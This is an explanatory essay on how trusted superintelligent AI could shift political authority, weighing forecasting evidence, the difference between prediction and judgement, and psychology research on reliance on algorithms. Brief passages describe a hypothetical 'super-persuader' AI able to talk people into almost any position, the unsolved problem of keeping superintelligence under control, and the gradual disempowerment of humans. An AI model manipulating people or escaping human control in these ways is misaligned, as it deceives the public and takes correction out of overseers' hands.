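# How trusted superintelligent systems could change politics, institutions and inequality

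## The argument and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have asked how such systems would affect government if people came to trust them. For example, a finance minister might have an AI adviser that has forecast tax receipts, inflation and borrowing costs for five years, and has been right more often than her whole department. Her officials now want to leave the sales tax unchanged, but the adviser recommends raising it by two percentage points before the election. The decision is legally hers alone, but neither she nor her officials can work through the adviser's reasoning in the time available. If she follows its recommendations year after year, it becomes hard to say whether she or the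 adviser sets the country's taxes.

### Superintelligence and skill in one domain

The modern idea of superintelligence owes much to the mathematician Irving John Good. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity, in a passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* calls memorable. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

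Most later writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined it as an intellect far better than even the ablest people at almost everything, from scientific invention to wise judgement and social skills. The wording in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted by Wikipedia, is "virtually all domains of interest". The inclusion of social skills matters for politics because a minister needs to know what other parties will accept as much as she needs a revenue forecast.

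A superintelligence has broad abilities, unlike a machine with superhuman skill in a single domain. Bostrom ruled out Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it was good only at chess and was not vastly better than the best humans even there. Chess programs have since far surpassed every human player, but they still do not qualify. He also ruled out corporations and the scientific community. They can perform intellectual feats that no individual can, but they are not integrated into a single intellect, and in many fields they do worse than one person would. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

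A general superintelligence differs politically from a superhuman forecaster because it would also give the best available answer to whether a forecast should decide the matter. A government with only the forecaster still has to ask somebody else that question.

### Trust, delegation and institutions

A trusted system is one whose decisions or advice people act on without checking each one, because they believe it is competent and on their side. Trust requires both beliefs. A minister might think her AI adviser is brilliant but still hesitate to follow its advice because the firm that built it also sells to the banks she regulates. Reliance only means acting on a system's output, whether or not people say they trust it. An official can say in a survey that he distrusts the adviser and still paste its forecast into the budget every month.

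Delegation means that one party, the principal, gives another, the agent, the power to decide on its behalf. A minister delegates if she lets an AI system set the tax rate within a band and publish the result. If she instead reads the system's recommendation and signs it, she has not legally delegated anything, though in practice she may have if her signature has become a formality.

An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that determines who makes a decision, how they make it, and who is accountable for the result. Examples include ministries, courts, elections and central banks. Many of their features exist because human decision-makers have weaknesses. There are appeals because judges make mistakes, auditors because officials take bribes, and departments because no minister can read everything.

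### Four premises

Bostrom's 2003 paper contains the closest thing to an original statement of the argument. A superintelligence, he wrote, would outperform people on questions of policy and long-term planning, because it would better understand which policies lead to which results and which means best serve given aims. People could therefore delegate many investigations and decisions to it. Where they were unsure how to value an outcome, they could even ask it to estimate how they would have judged after very long and careful thought, with more memory and better intelligence. Bostrom offered this as an option. The political argument turns it into a forecast:

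1. The systems decide better than people.
2. People come to rely on them.
3. Reliance moves real authority to them, meaning effective control over a decision, whoever holds the legal right to make it.
4. Institutions that depend on human decision-makers change as a result.

An earlier, shorter version of the argument appears in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). Good predicted that properly motivated machines could make useful political and economic suggestions. He added that they would need to make up for the overpopulation and unemployment that their own success would cause. He set two conditions: the suggestions had to be sensible, and the machines had to come in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". The second condition is a joke, but it distinguishes whether a system is right from whether people believe it. Good also imagined a single machine under United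 Nations control as a possible route to world government. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, but said he might be wrong.

The argument assumes that the systems do broadly what people ask of them. That assumption is disputed. Good made docility a condition, and according to *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), the world still has to secure techniques for making superintelligent AI behave as intended.

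Even with that granted, each premise could be false independently of the others. One premise is that the systems decide better. Bostrom's version covers how to achieve *given* aims, and it extends to ethics only to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit. If the minister and her officials disagree about whether pensioners or parents should pay, five years of accurate forecasts will do little to settle it. Bostrom also warned that artificial intellects might avoid some human errors but be more prone to others that "not even the most hapless human would make". An associate editor of the volume with Good's 1962 essay raised a different doubt in a note at its end, suggesting that in some very hard fields (the example was psychical research) human investigators might draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. How far these doubts apply has to be judged from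 the evidence on performance.

Superior advice can also go unused. A minister may expect to lose her seat for following a machine, even if it turns out to be right, and otherwise opposed parties may agree to keep it out of budget decisions. It is just as possible for people to come to rely on a system that does not deserve their trust. Bostrom and colleagues describe a "super-persuader", a system skilled enough in argument and rhetoric to talk almost any unaided person or group into almost any position. Such a system could get people to rely on it without having a good record.

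Relying on someone does not always give them authority. A minister relies on engineers to tell her what load a bridge will bear, but she decides whether to build it, and she can find another engineer. There may also be some matters that people cannot delegate at all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, argues that people cannot always leave the great challenges of an AI transition to future AI systems. Its examples include new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and the moral standing of digital beings.

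Many institutions have outlived the loss of their authority. The British monarch, for example, still assents to every act of Parliament. Anyone who expects institutions to change therefore has to say what would count as change, since elections could keep their ballot boxes and turnout while deciding less and less. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* points to a deeper pressure on institutions: intelligent machines would end the roughly equal distribution of intelligence among members of society, and perhaps with it a long trend toward social equality. "Gradual disempowerment" refers to the fear that humans would lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any sudden takeover.

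If a reader gives each of the four premises, purely for illustration, an 80% chance conditional on the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. That figure would understate the chance that institutions change, because people might hand authority to a mediocre system that impressed them. Doubts about whether machines really decide better therefore weaken the conclusion less than one might expect, and less than doubts about whether reliance moves authority.

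### The opposing view

The opposing view is that societies would absorb such systems and keep most of their conflicts, inequalities and differences. People can hold this view and still accept that the systems would be brilliant.

Most people already rely on expertise they cannot check. Patients take pills without reading the trials, and few members of any parliament could audit their central bank's model of inflation. Politics still functions even though whole professions and industries know things that voters don't. Governments manage this imperfectly, by consulting rival experts and dismissing those who fail. Bostrom and colleagues describe a decision-maker who cannot follow a technical argument and so treats AI as a black box, about which accredited experts issue cryptic and sometimes conflicting edicts. They think this person is probably at a disadvantage against one who understands how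 AI works. But rulers depended on experts they could not check long before computers existed.

More fundamentally, conflict of interest, scarcity and difference do not come from a lack of intelligence. Two towns might share a river too small for both their farms. Even if a perfect hydrologist told them what crops and jobs each division of the water would yield, and both towns believed it, they would still want different divisions. Likewise, people who accept all the same facts can disagree about religion in schools or the retirement age because they care about different things. Bostrom and colleagues assume throughout that superintelligence arrives, and they still describe the distribution of wealth, status and power as a matter of perennial political struggle.

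This argument looks weakest where it relies on scarcity. By one calculation, a world economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size could pay every person $40,000 a year out of 5% of its output. Wealth on that scale would settle many disputes, but it could not give everyone the house with the best view or the deciding vote.

Another objection is that change will be slow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI methods, applications and adoption advance on different timescales, so the large economic and social effects will take decades. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They consider "superintelligent" AI, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent, so they reject the argument's first premise. *AI is not normal technology*,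 a reply on the web forum LessWrong, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that the real question is whether AI might transform what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. The pace of change alone cannot settle the disagreement, because people could still lose their authority if the process took forty years.

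The comparison with existing experts is strong only while the systems remain specialists. A minister can check an economist's advice against a lawyer's because other people are competent to judge both. If a single system outperformed everyone in every field, including at judging experts, she would lose that check unless she could consult several systems that were independent of one another. The point about interests is stronger because it does not depend on how capable the systems are.

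### What would happen, what people would accept, what would be right

Writers on both sides often fail to separate these three questions. The first is whether the minister will follow her adviser on the sales tax, which is a prediction. The second is whether voters would tolerate such a tax, which concerns legitimacy in the sociological sense, the public belief that a ruler has the right to rule. The third is whether she ought to hand the decision over, which concerns legitimacy in the normative sense, whether a ruler actually has that right.

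Bostrom and colleagues' discussion of political participation shows that questions about outcomes, acceptance and right can have different answers. They note that participation brings more information and perspectives into a decision and helps ensure that it reflects many people's interests. A superintelligence might weaken both of these grounds by gathering the evidence itself and learning people's preferences from their behaviour. Those are predictions about how well decisions would turn out. In a footnote, they add that participation may make decisions look legitimate, which bears on acceptance. Participation may also be good in itself, and no record of accurate forecasts could refute that. They allow that people might one day find it "quaint and perverse" to take part in politics if their interventions only made outcomes worse, but that would be a change in what people accept and would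 leave the question of right open.

The super-persuader makes it harder to ignore the difference between a system being accepted and having the right to govern. Agreement normally matters a great deal morally, since it can make what would have been a theft a gift. Bostrom and colleagues argue that if a system could get almost anyone to agree to almost anything, agreement would no longer be enough to make most transactions acceptable. They suggest that consent might count as valid only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" had approved the deal. Citizens would then need to rely on one system before they could validly agree to be governed by another.

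## What it means for a system to decide better than people

The argument's first premise, that the systems decide better than people, conflates two abilities that *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) separates. Prediction means working out what will happen. Judgement means working out the payoffs, or how much each possible outcome matters to whoever is deciding. The paper interprets recent progress in AI as progress in prediction, so the premise depends largely on how much a better predictor improves a decision.

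### The flood barrier

Suppose a coastal town can build a flood barrier for 40 million, and a trusted system estimates a 10% chance of a serious flood during the barrier's life. Assume the barrier would prevent all the damage. One minister values that damage at 300 million. Her expected loss without the barrier is 10% of that, or 30 million, which is less than the barrier costs, so she decides against it. Another minister values the damage at 500 million. His expected loss is 50 million, so he builds it. Both accept the forecast, and they may even agree on the repair bill and differ only over how much weight to give deaths or the loss of a medieval church.

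Building makes sense when the probability of a flood times the value of the damage exceeds the cost of 40 million. The first minister would build at any probability above 13.3%, and the second at any above 8%. If the system revised its forecast to 20%, both would build, and at 5% neither would. Better prediction can end their dispute if it moves the forecast outside the range between 8% and 13.3%, but it can't settle who is right within that range. A perfect forecast would always end the dispute, because both ministers would build if they knew a flood was coming and neither would if they knew it wasn't. It would not help with a third minister who wants the land to return to salt marsh and would refuse the barrier even if the flood were certain.

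One decision is better than another only relative to how someone values the outcomes. The same system could therefore give two ministers excellent but opposite advice if they value the outcomes differently.

The system might also take over judgement. Bostrom suggests that people could ask a superintelligence how they would value an outcome after long reflection, which would turn judgement into another prediction. This would save people effort because, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, somebody has to think about the payoff in each potential state of the world, and a flood has thousands of them. But the two ministers might still hold different values after long reflection, in which case the system would return two answers.

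Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement is not too difficult, so better forecasts make it more valuable to know what you want. They also find that in complex settings the effect depends heavily on whether better prediction allows people to automate the decision. In a companion paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they show that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them, so delegating a decision to a system does not mean the system decides better.

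### Formulas against experts

The evidence that machines can predict better than people is seventy years old, and it comes from very simple statistical formulas. *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the psychologist Paul Meehl, reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of a formula, for outcomes such as success in training, relapse into crime and recovery from mental illness. By Meehl's count, the formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one of the studies.

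William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, they clearly beat the clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies and clearly lost in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties. Experience did not remove the clinicians' disadvantage, and they did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

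These formulas used less information than the clinicians had, but they predicted more accurately, largely because they always gave the same answer to the same facts. Meehl also saw that they would fail when an unusual fact they didn't include changed the outcome. A formula may correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema on most Friday nights, but an observer who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday should ignore it. Unfortunately, experts tend to see such exceptions more often than they occur.

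*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested the same idea on bail decisions, using data on roughly 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under New York law, judges deciding whether to jail or release a defendant before trial could consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the current charge, the defendant's age and the criminal record. In simulations, the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released did not return to court.

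Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have jailed the right people because of something the records omit, such as a defendant's manner in court or a family in the front row. To get around this, the study compared judges who differ in leniency but are assigned similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and the remaining 80 are compared with the strict judge's 80. All of these defendants were released, so the comparison requires no guesses about what jailed people would have done. The algorithm did better on this test too. The headline figures do require such guesses, because they let the algorithm release people whom every judge might have jailed, so they are less certain than the finding that the algorithm did better than the judges.

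Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that judges appear to respond to noise as if it were signal. Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author, has since described judges freeing many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones, and the same judge treating similar cases differently from day to day.

Even so, the study measured prediction. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the defendant is the only carer for two children may have judged the risk correctly but also considered the children's welfare, which the algorithm's objective leaves out. The researchers checked other outcomes, including violent crime and racial disparities, and found that the algorithm could still improve on the judges, though no study can test for every consideration a judge might weigh.

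### AI forecasters in 2026

Bail algorithms learn from hundreds of thousands of similar cases, but ministers mostly face questions that have come up only once, such as whether a particular ceasefire will hold. Until recently, only people could attempt those questions. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now attempt them too, using software that makes them search for evidence and argue over it before giving a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of one such system from the company FutureSearch. When asked for the chance that respiratory infections such as colds would fall by half in the United States by 2040, it sent out several sub-agents, read 16 websites within two minutes, and answered 7% after five minutes. Its reasons included the large number of cold viruses and the lack of a national count of colds.

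On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a website where people and programs compete to put accurate probabilities on future events. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, there were hundreds of entrants, and AIs also came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The article adds that the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that a four-month contest can't test forecasts over years.

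A harder test compares the best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals since 2024, where zero would mean a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
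| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Bots have nearly caught up with professional forecasters but have not yet overtaken them. In the spring round, Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions both groups answered, though the bots tended to win by larger margins when they won. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

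The other main yardstick is ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute that compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. However, the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it covered the time since then with a statistical extrapolation that it admits grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally work in teams and revise. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the result, but the objection is fair. It also cites Metaculus's professionals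 leading the bots "by a large margin", which was truer of 2024 and 2025 than of 2026.

Both tests at least concern future events. Many earlier claims of parity relied on back-testing, in which researchers ask a model about past events and try to keep the answers from it. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven Metaculus analyses, argues against trusting these claims because search results can leak the outcome and models are bad at ignoring information they already have.

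On short-range questions with clear answers, the best AI forecasters are about as good as the best people. They are also far cheaper and faster. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. For most governments, price and speed matter more than a small gain in accuracy, because few ministries consult superforecasters at all. The forecasting company Mantic has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

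But the finance minister needs to know what would happen *if* she raised the sales tax, which forecasters call a conditional question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions, around late 2025, the AIs did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought the AIs were still behind top superforecasters and expected them to improve gradually.

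Even a good conditional forecast may mislead her. Governments often raise taxes when their finances are already in trouble, so a tax rise can be a reliable sign of a coming recession without causing one. She needs a causal forecast, which holds everything else fixed, but nobody can observe the world in which she made the other choice. The institute's researchers are trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

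Long-range forecasts are also hard to check. Nobody will be able to score the 7% forecast for the common cold until 2040, and planning a flood barrier might require forecasts that reach even further. Both the systems and the people they compete against have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. For now, the evidence for the premise is strongest on questions that tournaments can score within a few months, and thin on the kind that policy depends on.

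### Chaos, dispersed knowledge and conflicting preferences

A superintelligence would presumably do much better than these systems. Some obstacles to good decisions, though, do not look like shortages of intelligence.

One is chaos, in which small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measuring everything ten times more accurately adds about 3.3 doublings, or less than a week of warning, and the next tenfold improvement adds only the same again. The gains may be even smaller for the atmosphere. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in *The Predictability of a Flow Which Possesses Many Scales of Motion* (1969) that errors in the smallest eddies grow fastest, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last, up to a fixed limit. Hindustan Times puts that limit at about 15 days.

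The reply is that many decisions don't need the date of the storm. The barrier decision needs the chance of a flood over several decades, which a system can estimate from tide records and climate trends. The system might also propose movable gates that need only two days' notice, which would make the longer forecast unnecessary. This seems right to me about the engineering, but the perfect forecast that would have reconciled the two ministers is still unavailable. And where the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted, a superintelligence could beat them only narrowly, though nobody knows how much of politics this applies to.

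Another obstacle is that knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that economic planners can't simply calculate from known data, because the relevant facts are local and short-lived, and no central office ever holds them all. One of his examples is a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. Prices let people respond to such facts without anyone having to collect them. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users all over the world use less of it without knowing why it is scarce.

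Hayek was thinking of planners who used paper forms. A system that reads every invoice and sensor, and talks with millions of people a day, could collect far more knowledge than they could, which is a serious reply to his argument. The reply is weaker where people have reasons to mislead the system. If a farmer's share of a river depends on how much water he says he needs, he will ask for too much. The system also cannot collect knowledge that does not exist yet, such as what a customer will pay for a product she has never seen. It could run auctions and trials to find out, but it would then be relying on something like a market.

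AI forecasters already rely on markets. ForecastBench shows its entrants the current prediction-market price on some questions, and in *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any of them improved on it. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved questions to assess, 442 had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had demonstrably beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times comparison in which an AI forecasting American interest-rate decisions matched the market and at one point reported relying heavily on market-based trackers. One counterexample is a developer at the forecasting firm Preseen who turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. But one account's success among so many traders is weak evidence, and if such systems do win consistently,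 their trades will add their information to the market price.

Combining conflicting preferences is another problem. Suppose the flood-prone town has three equal-sized groups of voters and can build the barrier, move the houses, or insure everyone and do nothing else.

- Shopkeepers prefer the barrier, then moving, then insurance.
- Farmers prefer moving, then insurance, then the barrier.
- Pensioners prefer insurance, then the barrier, then moving.

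Two of the three groups prefer the barrier to moving, two prefer moving to insurance, and two prefer insurance to the barrier. Whichever option is chosen, a majority prefers another, so a system told to do what most people want would have no coherent instruction to follow.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that changing the voting rule cannot fully solve this problem. His theorem covers any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. It sets two conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too, and the group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. The only rules that meet both conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. This remains true if a superintelligent system chooses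 or applies the rule.

The usual reply to Arrow is that his rules use only rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel. If the pensioners barely mind which option wins and the farmers mind desperately, a system that could measure this might find a good answer. But somebody would still have to judge how to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's, and whether loud people should count for more. A more promising reply is that circles do not always arise. When voters can all place the options on one scale, say from cheap to expensive, and each prefers options nearer to his own favourite, majority voting gives a consistent ranking. A clever mediator could also invent a fourth option that everybody likes better. I expect a superintelligence would be extremely good at this, and many disputes that now look like clashes of values might persist only because nobody has thought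 of such an option. The remaining disputes would need a rule for choosing whose preference gives way, which forecasting cannot provide.

### Chess and the weather

Chess has already undergone the change that the argument predicts for politics. A phone can now run an engine that would beat the world champion, yet people still hold world championships. When Gukesh Dommaraju took the title from Ding Liren in 2024, spectators could use an engine to see each mistake within seconds. Players also train with engines, but tournament organisers forbid them to consult one during a game. Replacing both players with stronger software would have defeated the purpose of the event, which was a contest between people.

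In weather forecasting, by contrast, people don't care whether a person or a machine produced the forecast as long as it is right. A human forecaster who insisted on working by hand, and produced worse forecasts as a result, could not justify it.

Some public decisions are like weather forecasting, where accuracy matters most. A government estimating how many hospital beds a city will need in January, or how much vaccine to order once it has decided whom to protect, should want the best predictor it can get. Other acts are more like chess, where it matters that people are the ones playing. An apology from a head of state for a past massacre would lose its meaning if a system had decided on it and she had merely read it out. A jury trial may be similar, because some defendants want the verdict of their peers as well as an accurate one. An election may be too, since no one would replace it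 with a forecast of its result, however good the forecast.

One weakness of the comparison with chess is that a bad move in chess hurts only the player. If a town insists on human flood warnings and they come an hour later than the machine's, people can drown, including some who never cared who issued the warnings. Anyone who claims that human participation is what matters therefore needs to show that its value outweighs the harm from worse outcomes. That is easier to show for an apology than for a bail hearing, where a mistaken prediction can put someone in jail.

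Most important decisions combine prediction and judgement. In a bail hearing, someone must predict whether the defendant will flee, and the New York evidence suggests that judges should often defer to a formula on this. Deciding how much risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted takes judgement. The defendant's chance to speak to a person who must listen may also be valuable, whatever the outcome. The sales tax decision similarly involves a forecast of receipts, a choice between pensioners and parents, and a vote in parliament. If a system forecast receipts better than anyone, the minister would have good reason to rely on its forecast, but whether it should also have any authority over the choice or the vote is a question about who has the right to rule.

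## Why people do or do not rely on such a system

The argument's second premise, that people come to rely on the systems, is a claim about behavior, so evidence that the systems are accurate can't establish it. The relevant evidence comes mostly from psychology experiments and opinion polls, and reliance looks much less likely in the polls than in the experiments.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

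Trust and reliance describe people, whereas a system is trustworthy if it really is competent and on its users' side. Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the other two. Suppose the coastal town builds movable flood gates, and its harbour master gets a warning system to help her decide when to close them.

She might think the system is excellent, although a sensor has slipped and it now misses high tides. If a bylaw requires her to wait for a human forecaster, she trusts an untrustworthy system without relying on it. Or the council might have dismissed the forecaster to save money. She rightly thinks the warnings are little better than guesses, but she closes the gates when one arrives because she has nothing else to go on. She relies on the system, but she doesn't trust it and it isn't trustworthy. Finally, the system might have been right on all but one night in ten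 years. On that night a false alarm stranded the fishing fleet, and she has ignored the warnings ever since. The system is trustworthy, but she neither trusts it nor relies on it.

Research on public attitudes often fails to distinguish trust in AI from willingness to use it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that "trust" dominated their vocabulary, although only about a tenth focused on it. The review separates trust from acceptance, which it defines as willingness to use AI. It also found that the empirical studies almost never covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Predictions about how people would treat a superintelligence therefore have to be extrapolated from how they treat much weaker systems.

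### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

The best-known evidence against the premise is *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In the first of its five experiments, 361 people used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done on their course. Some first saw a statistical model make 15 of these forecasts, along with how each one turned out. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more forecasts would depend on the model's accuracy or their own.

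Most participants who had not seen the model at work chose to rely on it, but most of those who had seen it chose their own forecasts, even though the model was more accurate. Some did so after watching it outperform them. Across the five experiments, people's forecasts had 15% to 97% more error than the model's. Participants also lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistakes.

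Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then revise their guess. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice. Someone who guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 160 has moved halfway, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Everyone received the same advice, but people gave it an average weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from other people.

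These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's participants were also happy to use a model whose mistakes they hadn't seen. Logg mainly compared the algorithm's advice with advice from strangers, while Dietvorst's participants mostly had to give up their own judgement to use the model. When Logg and colleagues offered people a choice between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm shrank. Advice also leaves people in control, and a later paper by Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

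Reliance also depends on the task. Xin Qin and colleagues' *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies and found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and see no need for individual treatment. Both conditions tend to hold for fraud detection, but in therapy people usually want individual treatment. In a spring 2026 survey of Americans, YouGov (2026) found that 32% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 23% to make ethical ones. By this logic, revenue forecasts from a finance minister's AI adviser would win acceptance more easily than its advice on who should pay.

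A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes, which should weaken aversion, but people would also use it far more. If officials consulted a system 100,000 times a day and it was wrong once in every thousand cases, it would make 100 mistakes a day, any one of which could become a news story. Professionals may resist longest. Logg and colleagues tested 70 people who worked on national security forecasts and found that they relied less on algorithmic advice than ordinary participants did, which made them less accurate. Ministers and their officials probably resemble this group more than they resemble people guessing weights online.

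### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had participants monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid and some without. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that the aid did not flag (errors of omission) and followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and instruments that were always correct (errors of commission).

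Recent experiments with language models have found much the same. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those given sound advice. All of the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in AI, so knowing something about its weaknesses did not protect them.

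In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Participants consulted it more than half the time. In the first of three experiments, people with the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. Paying for correct answers and giving feedback did not remove the pattern.

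These experiments planted far more errors than a good system would make. A doctor whose adviser was right 99 times in 100 might treat patients best by following its advice and spending the time saved on something else. But the fewer errors a system makes, the less practice people get at catching them, and a rare error might be a large one.

The same person can easily show both algorithm aversion and automation bias. Dietvorst's participants saw every error alongside the right answer, whereas most of the doctors' errors would have been noticed only if somebody had checked. A minister might therefore stop relying on a system for inflation figures after everyone saw it get last month's wrong, but keep following its advice on school funding, where the effects of a mistake might take twenty years to show and have a dozen other possible causes. Reliance would then grow fastest on the decisions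 where errors are hardest to see, which is nearly the opposite of what a cautious government would want.

### Use without trust

In opinion polls, most people say they do not trust AI, but a growing number use it. Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,397 American adults in March 2026 for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and found that 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time barely changed, from 22% (Quinnipiac University, 2025) to 21%. At least 30% of adults in the 2026 survey had therefore used AI for research without saying they trusted its information most of the time.

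This contradiction, which a Quinnipiac computer scientist called striking, may not be one, because people can use a chatbot without relying on it. Plenty of people ask one about a rash and then see a doctor instead of acting on the answer. Pollsters rarely ask what people did next, so the rise in use is only indirect evidence of reliance.

Trust in chatbots for information about government may also be rising, though from a very low base. According to *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, the share of Americans who get such information from a chatbot at least once a day rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. The share with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in that information rose from 3% to 7%. Only 20% had that much trust in national newspapers and 12% in social media, so some of the distrust of chatbots is a general distrust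 of sources.

People are most reluctant to rely on an AI system when it would make the decisions. Another AP-NORC poll, of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, but only 10% to decide whom to vote for. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% held that view and about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% said they would refuse a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor.

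Quinnipiac also asked people to imagine that AI had been proven more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on AI alone, 14% on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. The pollsters interpreted this as distrust, but wanting both can be sensible if a doctor catches some of the machine's mistakes. If the doctor mostly defers to the machine, as the automation bias experiments suggest, patients would be relying on the machine while believing they relied on the doctor. Many governments might find a similar arrangement convenient, in which a minister signs off on the system's decisions but mostly defers to it.

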